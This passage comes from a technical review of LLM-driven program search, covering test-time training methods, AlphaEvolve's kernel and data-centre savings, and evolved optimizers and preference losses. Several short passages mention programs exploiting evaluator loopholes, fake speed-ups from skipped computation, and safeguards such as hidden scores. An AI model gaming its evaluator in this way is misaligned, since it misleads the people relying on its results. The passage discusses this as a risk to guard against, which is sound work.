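EvoTune, which Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, adds training to a loop modelled on FunSearch. It uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of programs to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the other. EvoTune takes the programs written from one prompt and pairs some from the better half with some from the worse half. It also pairs working programs with failed ones. Each round of training restarts from the original weights and uses good examples from the whole search.

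The researchers tested three small models on online bin packing, the Traveling Salesman Problem and flatpack (fitting small blocks into a grid). Each search produced up to 22,400 programs, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table shows how much training reduced the optimality gap (the distance from the best possible result) compared with keeping the same model frozen. It covers the 50 best programs from each search, tested on new problems.

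| Model | Bin packing | Traveling Salesman | Flatpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Granite 3.1, 2 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion | 12% | 1.4% | 8% |

Training helped in all nine cases, but the comparison is at an equal number of programs and doesn't count the extra computing that training needs. In seven of the nine cases, after 16,000 programs the trained model had already beaten the frozen model's final result. In those cases, training would still be worthwhile if it added less than about 40% to the computing used by the search.

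Surina and colleagues also tried putting more example programs in the prompt, but this did not improve the results considerably. This suggests that training did something a longer prompt did not, at least for models this small.

Training can also make a model's proposals too similar. EvoTune limits this with a forward KL penalty, which discourages the model from abandoning any kind of program the original model would write. In a test on bin packing, forward KL produced better programs and more distinct scores than the usual penalty, reverse KL. Even so, Surina and colleagues found it much easier to raise the average score than to improve the best programs.

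### ThetaEvolve: training on a changing database

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, trained models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters inside a loop based on OpenEvolve. At each step, the system picks 32 parent programs and writes 16 children for each, 512 in total. Its training rule, GRPO, compares each child with the others from the same prompt, as in the example above, and divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores. Programs that copy anything already in the database get a negative reward, because the model could otherwise learn to earn a safe reward by repeating its best program.

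These are the average results of three runs with the 8-billion-parameter model. The frozen version had about half as many programs again.

| Problem | Frozen, 51,200 programs | Trained, 33,280 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of radii of 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Flatness of a sum's density (higher is better) | 0.9418 | 0.9444 |
| Variant of the peak-density problem (lower is better) | 1.549 | 1.521 |
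| Determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix (higher is better) | 0.552 | 0.570 |

The variant in the third row allows functions with negative values. The last problem is to fill a matrix with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. Training helped there, but mathematicians had reached 0.936 on the same scale by 2003.

Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its average on circle packing from 2.10 to 2.35. On the matrix problem, however, the frozen version did slightly better on average when it had three times as many programs.

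Two further tests help explain the gains. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the small model only for writing edits in the right format, it did no better than the frozen model. So the model was learning more than the format from the evaluator's score. When they trained the model but always started from the initial program, it did worse than a frozen model that built on earlier programs. If good programs are almost impossible to write from scratch, the model gets few good examples to learn from.

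### TTT-Discover: training for the best result

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, but a search needs only one excellent program. Suppose two versions of a model both average 10 points. The steady version always scores 10, while the risky one scores 9 in 90% of attempts and 19 in the rest. If the record is 15, the steady version will never break it, but the risky one has a 99.5% chance of breaking it within 50 attempts.

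TTT-Discover, introduced by Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, uses a training objective that prefers the risky version:

J_β = (1/β) log E[e^{βR}],

where R is the score and E means the average over the model's proposals. The factor 1/β, added here, keeps the result in points. The larger β is, the more the best scores count:

| β | Steady version | Risky version |
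|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (ordinary average) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Very large | 10 | 19 |

The objective also changes which programs the model learns from. Here are the advantages of the four programs from the first example:

| Score | Ordinary average | Best-result objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −1.00 |
| 8 | +1 | −0.64 |
| 9 | +2 | −0.02 |
| 10 | +3 | +1.66 |

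Training for the average makes three of the programs more likely, whereas training for the best result does this only for the top one. A large β can make training unstable early on, but a small β gives too weak a signal later, when improvements are tiny, so TTT-Discover adjusts β for each starting program. It chooses starting programs by the best score among their children, with a bonus for those it has tried less often.

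The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. To reduce computation, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 programs per step, or 25,600 programs in all, and cost about $500. The tasks came from mathematics, kernel writing, programming contests and the analysis of gene activity in single cells.

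The clearest comparison with a frozen model comes from one kernel used in protein-structure prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave every version the same number of programs and recorded the running time of its fastest kernel, in microseconds:

| Training | Always starting from scratch | Building on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| For the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
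| For the best result | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. As in ThetaEvolve, training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Among the versions that built on earlier programs, training for the average cut the running time by only 4%, while training for the best result cut it by 42%. This strongly supports training for the best result on this task, though the table appears to show only one run per version.

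### Are the records due to training?

TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's results for two of the three main mathematical problems, Erdős's overlap problem and the peak-density problem. Some of these comparisons involve 8-billion-parameter models, which are probably much smaller than AlphaEvolve's Gemini models. A small model's ability to compete with them is impressive, but the systems also had different prompts and budgets, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of training.

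ThetaEvolve's two records are particularly weak evidence that training helps. On circle packing, it beat ShinkaEvolve by less than a millionth, and its version with frozen weights also beat AlphaEvolve. For the peak-density record, ThetaEvolve started from AlphaEvolve's solution and did not train the model.

A fairer comparison keeps the model and the loop the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, ran TTT-Discover's loop with frozen models, both with and without a written memory. To build the memory, the model regularly summarizes which mistakes to avoid and which ideas have raised the score, and later prompts include these notes. All rows except AlphaEvolve's use gpt-oss-120b.

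| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | Peak density (lower is better) | Flatness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, frozen | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Repeated sampling, frozen | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover's loop, frozen | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover, trained | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover's loop, frozen with memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

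Training beat the plain frozen loop on all three problems, but the frozen loop with memory did slightly better. Results with an 8-billion-parameter model were similar, except that training made no difference on peak density. Memory also beat training in all three tests that used ThetaEvolve's loop.

The margins are small, and Liu and colleagues copied the scores for the trained runs from the earlier papers instead of repeating those runs. Chance also matters. On the Erdős problem, for example, repeated sampling beat the frozen loop that built on earlier programs. Repeated sampling also beat AlphaEvolve, which suggests that part of TTT-Discover's improvement on that problem came from the model or the setup.

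The difference in computing is much clearer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training used about six times as much computing as the frozen search with memory. Combining training with memory did worse than memory alone on the two problems Liu and colleagues tried. Surina and colleagues' finding that longer prompts helped little may not apply to well-organized notes.

### Reasons to keep the model frozen

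A frozen search can use closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot train, and can switch to a better one at any time. In their work on Zarankiewicz numbers, Bhan and colleagues began with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, then replaced Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 after 100 rounds. They found that the cheaper models could design a good basic program, but that a stronger one was needed to get close to the known limits. A new model can read the old database immediately, but weight changes from training are usually of no use to a different model.

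Freezing the weights also avoids the risk that training on one problem will weaken the model's other abilities, although this matters less if the researchers discard the model after the search. The greater risk is that training stops the model from proposing a method that would have become useful later.

Failures are also easier to trace with a frozen model, because any change in its behaviour must come from its prompts or from chance. If a program exploits a loophole in the evaluator, the user can fix the evaluator and delete the program and its descendants. A model trained during the search may have learned to exploit the loophole, so the user may also have to restore earlier weights.

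Training can be unstable too. In *PACEvolve++*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that programs' scores are often almost equal late in a search. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 2.63597 and 2.63598 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 2, so the model may learn from noise. The best-result objective may instead rely too heavily on a few unusually high scores. Yan and colleagues add that a single training step with 512 programs can use more resources than an entire search designed to use few programs.

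### Reasons to train it

The main argument for training is that a frozen model never gets better at the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare it to a student who can never internalize new ideas, and note that learning has often overtaken search on hard problems such as Go. A frozen system can retain more than this analogy suggests, as the results with memory show. But training beat the plain frozen loop in most direct comparisons, including all nine in the EvoTune study, and it lets researchers get strong results from open models they can run themselves.

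Training only part of the system avoids some of the drawbacks. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter adviser to suggest changes and left the coding to GLM-5.2, a much stronger frozen model. On a problem about packing irregular shapes, the system scored 91.9 out of 100 with a trained adviser and 84.9 with a frozen one. When the small model wrote the programs itself, it scored only 41.6 even after training.

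In the same study, the contents of the adviser's prompt affected results more than training the adviser did. Adding a summary of a second program to the prompt lowered the packing score from 91.9 to 82.1. On the kernel task, the same addition made the program 5% faster, compared with about 2% from training.

### Does the skill carry over?

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on one problem helps with others. They took the 1.5-billion-parameter model from step 150 of its best circle-packing run, froze it and used it in new searches. On circle packing, search with this model improved faster and reached a better score than search with the original model. The new searches did not inherit the old database, so the advantage must have come from the weights.

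The same model also did better on average than the original model on problems it had not trained on, and often matched models trained on those problems, but its best results improved only slightly. This is promising evidence that a model can learn a general skill at improving programs, but it comes from one very small model. A larger model may already have much of this skill.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' kernels also ran quickly on types of chip they had not used during the search, but this does not show that the model would be better at a new task. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes another approach, used for a family of models called Finch, in which developers train a model on records of many searches so that it can apply what it learns to new tasks.

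### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a leading model with a trained copy of itself when both use the same total computing. In such a test, the frozen version should have a good memory and use the computing saved on training to try more programs. The test would also need several runs on each of several problems, because many of the differences reported so far are small enough to be luck. Outside researchers cannot run it on closed models, and training a large open model is expensive, which is why Jiang and colleagues trained only the adviser.

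## Has program search made AI training and computing cheaper?

Program search has made AI training and computing somewhat cheaper. Google's best-documented savings are about 1% of the time it takes to train Gemini and 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres. Even these small percentages save a lot of money because Google spends so much on both. Some individual pieces of code have sped up much more.

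### Cutting up a matrix product

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big matrices. A chip's fastest memory is too small to hold them whole, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and works through the tiles one at a time. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, a kernel using 128 × 128 tiles loads every number 32 times. Using 256 × 256 tiles reduces that to 16, but they take up four times as much fast memory and may not fit. Large tiles can also waste work at the edges. A matrix with 300 rows needs two tiles of 256, so 212 of the 512 rows the chip processes are padding.

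The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the kernel's other operations. Engineers can test many sizes for every new shape, which interrupts researchers, or write a general rule, which can take months. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule as code that takes the matrix dimensions and returns the tile dimensions.

To score the rules, Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that users of the kernel needed. During the search, the evaluator timed the kernel with each proposed rule on half of these shapes, using real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The team kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on matrices it had not been fitted to. The rule decides only how to divide the work, so a bad rule could make the kernel slow but not wrong. This rules out the false speed-ups described earlier, in which a program is fast because it skips part of the computation.

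The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, and Google now uses the rule in production. Novikov and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the held-out shapes.

### What a faster kernel can save

The two percentages together show roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took. If a kernel takes a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then

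share of training time saved = f × (1 − 1/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If "23% faster" means s = 1.23, the kernel needs 18.7% less time, and f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If it means that the kernel needs 23% less time, f is about 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took about 4% to 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version could not save more than that. Here are the savings for f = 5.3%:

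| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times the original | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% |

The estimate is rough because Google rounded the saving to 1%. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could have been anywhere from 2% to 8%.

A search that keeps optimizing one kernel therefore soon has little training time left to save, however good its programs get. Large savings in training time need improvements to many parts of the code or to the training method itself. A later section discusses how such savings affect the next model.

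### Attention code

AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to FlashAttention, a common implementation of attention, in a model that Google runs at large scale on graphics processors (GPUs). AlphaEvolve edited the low-level instructions that a compiler had produced from the source code and already optimized. Programmers do not normally change these instructions by hand. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

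An edit here could easily break the calculation, so the evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The 32% speed-up applies to one configuration of one model. Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of the model's running time this code took, so readers cannot use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster the whole model runs.

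### Filling up the data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, those processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the machines for each new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

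The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses up processors and memory at the same rate. The sum c + m is smallest on machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
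| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The machine with 4 processors and 64 GB of memory ranks last because the job would leave it with 2 processors and 56 GB free, and much of that memory might go unused.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, before Google introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Borg checks which machines can run a job before the rule ranks them, so a bad score cannot put a job where it does not fit.

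The saving from AlphaEvolve's rule for ranking machines is the best supported in the white paper, because Google measured it in live use as well as in tests. It covers all of Google's computing, not only AI. Google had also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network for the ranking, but it chose AlphaEvolve's rule because the rule performed better and because engineers can read and debug its few lines of code.

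### A circuit that other tools also found

The evidence from chip design is weaker. AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But Google's automatic design tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

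Google's marketing gives a more favorable account. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) told potential customers that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by discovering more efficient circuits. They repeated the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures without new measurements.

### What Google reported in 2026

Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs by May 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve produced a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next generation of TPUs. Google did not say how much area or power the circuit saves.

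The same announcement contains several other figures:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less write amplification |
| Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| One of Klarna's largest models | Trains twice as fast, with better quality |
| Schrödinger's models of the forces between atoms | Training and use about four times as fast |

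Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit of data it receives. If storing 1 GB used to require writing 10 GB, a 20% reduction would lower that to 8 GB. For the compiler, AlphaEvolve supplied insights that led to new strategies, so people may have done much of the work.

All these figures come from Google and its customers. Novikov and colleagues describe how they tested the kernel, attention and scheduling results of 2025, but the 2026 announcement gives only the gains. It also leaves out how good the original code was, which matters most for the customers' results. Google's engineers had probably tuned Gemini's training code for years, while a customer's code may have had much easier improvements left in it, so Klarna's doubling of training speed isn't necessarily more impressive than Gemini's 1% gain.

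Other companies have built their own systems. ADRS (2025), a blog from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describes BitsEvolve, which the software company Datadog uses to speed up code for AI chips and ordinary processors. It produced code up to 1.6 times as fast as compiled models, a figure that also comes from the system's developers.

### Why computing suits the method

Timing a kernel takes seconds and requires no human judgment. A faster kernel then saves money every time it runs. If a search costs $10,000 and cuts a computing bill by 1%, it pays for itself once the bill passes $1 million.

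*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) gives further reasons why the performance of computer systems suits automated search. It is usually easy to check that a faster program still does its job, for instance that a load balancer has assigned every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. The code that matters is often short, so people can read what the search has found. Researchers in this field also already use simulators, which let them test ideas using few resources before changing a real system. In a survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms, the two stages that program search automates, took up over 40% of research time.

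Evolved code sometimes grows too long to read. The agents in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) write kernels with a median length of about 7,000 lines for Nvidia's B200 chips. People cannot audit these kernels as fast as the agents write them. The developers warn that any search good enough to speed up kernels will also find loopholes in the evaluator.

The benchmark for those kernels, Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench, contains 235 problems from 124 real models. It compares each kernel with a physical limit as well as with a baseline. The score is

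S = (t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol)),

where t_k is the kernel's time, t_b is the baseline's and t_sol is the time a perfect kernel would take at the limit of the hardware. Suppose the baseline takes 10 microseconds and the limit is 2. The baseline scores 0.5, a kernel that takes 6 microseconds scores 0.67, and a perfect one scores 1. The score shows how much room for improvement is left, which a plain speed-up does not. A score above 1 would mean that the kernel had beaten the hardware limit, so it would point to a faulty measurement or a cheat.

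### Placing experts on GPUs

Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve on 11 tasks, several of which concern the cost of running AI models. One task involves mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so if one expert is popular, its GPU is overloaded while the others sit idle. A balancing program therefore copies the popular experts and assigns each copy to a GPU. It has to do this again whenever demand changes.

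The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had published a program for this. It takes the experts from busiest to least busy and gives each to the GPU with the least work so far. It needed 540 milliseconds to make a new plan, mainly because it used a slow loop. An AI company that Cheng and colleagues do not name had a private version that deals out the experts in a zigzag instead. Suppose six experts have loads of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and there are three GPUs:

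| Method | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Zigzag 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 7 + 6 = 13 |

A computer can do the zigzag for all experts at once, without a loop, by rearranging a table. The private version took only 19.6 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well.

OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's slow program. The evaluator, a 168-line simulator, scored balance and the time needed to make a plan. After 300 rounds, which took about five hours and cost less than $10, the search had produced a program with similar balance. Cheng and colleagues describe it as five times as fast as the private version, but their summary of results gives a speed-up of two times. Outsiders cannot check which figure is right because the private version has not been released.

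Even a fivefold speed-up may save little money, because it shortens each planning step by about 16 milliseconds. If the GPUs had to wait for a new plan once a minute, this would save less than 0.03% of their time. If they had to wait once a second, it would save 1.6%. The work was also no better balanced across the GPUs. The average GPU still had only 66% as much work as the busiest one, the same as with DeepSeek's program and the private version. Improving the balance would probably save more than faster planning.

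The task has since become a common benchmark for search systems. *AgentDiscover* (2026) compared five systems on it. OpenEvolve scored lowest, at 0.127, and the paper's own system scored highest, at 0.153.

### The other Berkeley results

Results on the other tasks varied. These five cover most of the range:

| Task | Result | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs | 18.5% cheaper than the published method | up to $5 |
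| Reordering tables so that a language model can reuse earlier work | Similar reuse, with the reordering 3.9 times as fast | up to $7 |
| Renting machines that the provider may take back | 7% more savings on average than the published method | up to $20 |
| Sending data between clouds | Same cost as the published method | up to $5 |
| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, but predictions 14.2% worse | up to $20 |

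The evolved rule for rented machines is an example of the kind of idea the search can find. Cloud providers sell spare machines at a discount of 60% to 90%, but can take them back at any moment, and every switch to another machine takes setup time. When a job falls behind schedule, the best published rule uses any spare machine it can get. The evolved rule takes into account how long spare machines have recently lasted. If they keep disappearing and the deadline is not too close, it waits for a more stable one. The search used only 30% of the test data, but the final figure includes that 30% along with the rest.

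The costs in the table do not include the researchers' work on prompts and evaluators, which took a few hours to a few days per task. Different students ran the searches with different settings, and Cheng and colleagues did not run extensive ablations. The study therefore shows that program search can produce useful systems code on a small budget, but not how much evolution contributed to the results.

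### Evolving a cheap evaluator along with the code

The method is harder to use when a single test takes a day, as it can in processor design. *ArchAgent* (2026) connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a program that simulates processors, and evolved cache replacement rules, which determine what to remove from a small, fast memory when it is full. According to *ArchAgent v2* (2026), the rules found within a month of searching let processors complete 0.9% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rules on a heavily studied set of programs, and 5.3% more on Google's own multicore workloads. Google's May 2026 announcement gives a time of two days for such rules, compared with months of human work, but the two-day figure may apply to only some of them.

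DuoDiscover, which Shubham Agarwal and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tackles slow evaluation by having AI agents develop a cheap evaluator along with the code. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, adapted it to processor design a month later. A prefetcher guesses which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache in advance. Each agent edits a prefetcher and also builds its own quick test, called a yardstick. Only designs that do well on the yardstick go on to slower tests:

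| Test | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's yardstick | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Shortened simulations | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Full official test | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

The search took about 13 days. Running the full test on all 19,800 designs, one after another, would have taken more than 56 years.

A quick test is useful only if it ranks designs in nearly the same order as the full test. Kon and colleagues checked their shortened simulations on eight prefetchers from a public competition. By their measure of agreement, the shortened simulations put 26 of the 28 pairs in the right order. Running fewer programs at full length put only 21 in the right order and ranked the wrong prefetcher first. When an agent submits a design, the system reruns each yardstick and records how well it agrees with the slower simulations. The system also hides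 the official scores from the agents and rejects designs that use forbidden information.

The new system's best prefetcher raised the number of instructions per clock cycle by 9.2% over the competition's baseline, compared with 3.5% for the winning human design and 3.9% for ArchAgent v2, which uses AlphaEvolve. The search had not used most of the programs in the official test. Besides the yardsticks, two other differences may also explain the lead. The new system improved the prefetchers for all three levels of cache together and tested them on four-core processors throughout, whereas ArchAgent v2 worked on one level at a time and added four-core tests only at the end.

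Savings could come from smaller caches as well as from speed. Halving the largest cache slowed the baseline by 8.6%, but with the evolved prefetcher, the processor with the halved cache was 0.9% faster than the full-size baseline. Kon and colleagues estimate that on one AMD design the freed space would hold about 20% more cores. When they halved the second-level cache too, the processor was 6.2% slower overall than the full-size baseline even with the prefetcher, and 13% slower on Google's own workloads with four cores. So far, these gains have been shown only in simulation, and for general server processors rather than AI chips. Most of the researchers work at Google, but the benchmark is public, so other groups can compare their designs.

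## Can program search find better optimizers and training losses?

Program search has found optimizers and training losses that beat the standard ones in small tests, but most of these gains remain unproven for large models. Google has put one of these optimizers, Lion, into production. Several developers of leading language models have switched to a new optimizer called Muon, but people designed it.

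### What a better rule would change

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, for example by how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight.

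A faster kernel reduces the time needed to train the same model. A better optimizer can reach a lower loss from the same data, and a better loss function can change what the model learns. Both take only a few lines of code and work on any chip, so developers could reuse them in every later model. They also affect the whole training run, so an optimizer that made a model learn 1.1 times as fast, with no extra compute per step, would cut training time by 9%. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's by 1%.

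### Searches before language models

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to write formulas for optimizers. Each formula took two inputs, such as the gradient and its running average, applied a function to each and combined the results. They scored each formula by using it to train a two-layer image classifier for five passes through the training data and measuring the classifier's accuracy. They then used reinforcement learning to update the network that wrote the formulas, so it was not frozen.

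The search found two families of rules that check whether g and m point in the same direction:

- PowerSign changes each weight in proportion to e^(sign(g) × sign(m)) × g. It multiplies the gradient by 2.72 if the directions agree and by 0.37 if they don't.
- AddSign uses (1 + sign(g) × sign(m)) × g, so it doubles the gradient or skips the step.

Bello and colleagues found that these rules also helped larger models, raising accuracy by up to 0.4% on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. But when other researchers at Google later trained a more modern image model and tuned each rule well, PowerSign and AddSign reached about 77.4% accuracy, below the 78.9% reached by AdamW, the usual choice.

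*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to evolve the entire learning algorithm. Each program had one function to set up its variables, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. All three started empty, and random mutations filled them with operations from high-school mathematics. Good programs were rare. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method.

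Evolution still produced a two-layer neural network along with backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients. The researchers made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network uses. In a less restricted search for programs that tell pairs of image classes apart, the best program classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. Many better image classifiers already existed, but they relied on some techniques that programs in the search could not express.

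### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, limited the search to the optimizer and started it from AdamW. The result was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". Here are the two rules side by side, without a correction that AdamW applies early in training:

| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average the gradients | m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t | c_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t |
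| Average their squares | v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t² | – |
| Change the weights | w_{t+1} = w_t − η(m_t/(√v_t + ε) + λw_t) | w_{t+1} = w_t − η(sign(c_t) + λw_t) |
| Store the momentum | m_t, from the first step | m_t = β₂m_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t |

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size; λ is the weight decay; and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999 for AdamW, and 0.9 and 0.99 for Lion.

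Suppose a weight has a momentum of 0.2 and an average squared gradient of 0.04, and the next gradient is −1. AdamW and Lion both average the momentum with the new gradient to get 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. AdamW divides this by about 0.202, the square root of the updated average squared gradient, and lowers the weight by 0.40η, ignoring weight decay. Lion uses only the sign of the average and lowers the weight by the full learning rate η. Because its steps are larger, Lion needs a smaller learning rate, which in several of Chen and colleagues' experiments was a tenth of that used for the optimizer it was compared with. Lion also saves memory by storing one running average per weight instead of two.

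The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each round it picked two at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or changed one statement in the copy. The new program replaced the oldest. Scoring a program meant training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one Google AI chip. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

Most of the programs were broken or equivalent to earlier ones, so the researchers filtered them out before training. Software traced each program without real data and replaced any that would crash. It also computed a fingerprint of how the program's output depended on its inputs. If the fingerprint matched an earlier program's, the search reused the old score. This happened about 89% of the time and cut the computation needed roughly tenfold.

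Evolution beat both random search and a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much compute. The best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

The winning program still needed work by hand. After software had removed the statements with no effect, its core was:

1. m = 0.101g + 0.899v
2. v = 1.109m − 0.109g
3. update = m/√(m²)

Dividing a number by its absolute value leaves only its sign, so the third line simplifies to sign(m). Substituting the first line into the second gives v = 0.997v + 0.003g, an ordinary running average. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which turns this into Lion's 0.99v + 0.01g. They also deleted two functions that limited and distorted the gradient, after finding that the results were just as good without them. So the search found Lion's main idea, and people turned an obscure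 program into a rule that others could understand and use.

Lion did best on image tasks. It raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, though the gain shrank to 0.65 points when training used heavily altered copies of the images. It also trained an image generator to AdamW's final quality in fewer than half as many steps.

On two small text collections, Lion trained models 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. On a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with up to 7.5 billion parameters reached the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with either optimizer. Those trained with Lion scored slightly better on language tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably more reliable. They suggest that optimizers differ less when data is plentiful and of high quality, as it usually is for leading language models.

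In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) evolved 50 optimizers for 50 generations and found one that beat Adam by 2.6% on a combined score for image tasks. Like Lion, the evolved optimizer uses the sign of the gradient. The paper presents this as independent evidence for sign-based rules, but the agreement is less surprising because the search's few building blocks included a ready-made sign term.

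### DiscoPOP: a loss for learning from preferences

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used a frozen language model, GPT-4, to write training losses. The losses were for direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that EvoTune uses to learn from pairs of programs. Here the pairs are answers to a question, one of which people prefer. Let

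ρ = log(p_w/r_w) − log(p_l/r_l),

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and r_w and r_l are the probabilities before this training. A positive ρ means that the model has shifted toward the preferred answer.

GPT-4 saw several existing losses with their scores and wrote a new one. The evaluator used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 then graded that model's answers on a set of conversations called MT-Bench. The score went into the next prompt. After about 100 losses, the researchers picked one and named it DiscoPOP:

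loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s × e^(−βρ), with s = σ(βρ/0.05).

The first term contains the DPO loss. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the formula moves from the DPO loss to an exponential one as ρ increases. With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, the formulas give:

| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| −2 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
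| 2 | 0.644 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.598 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

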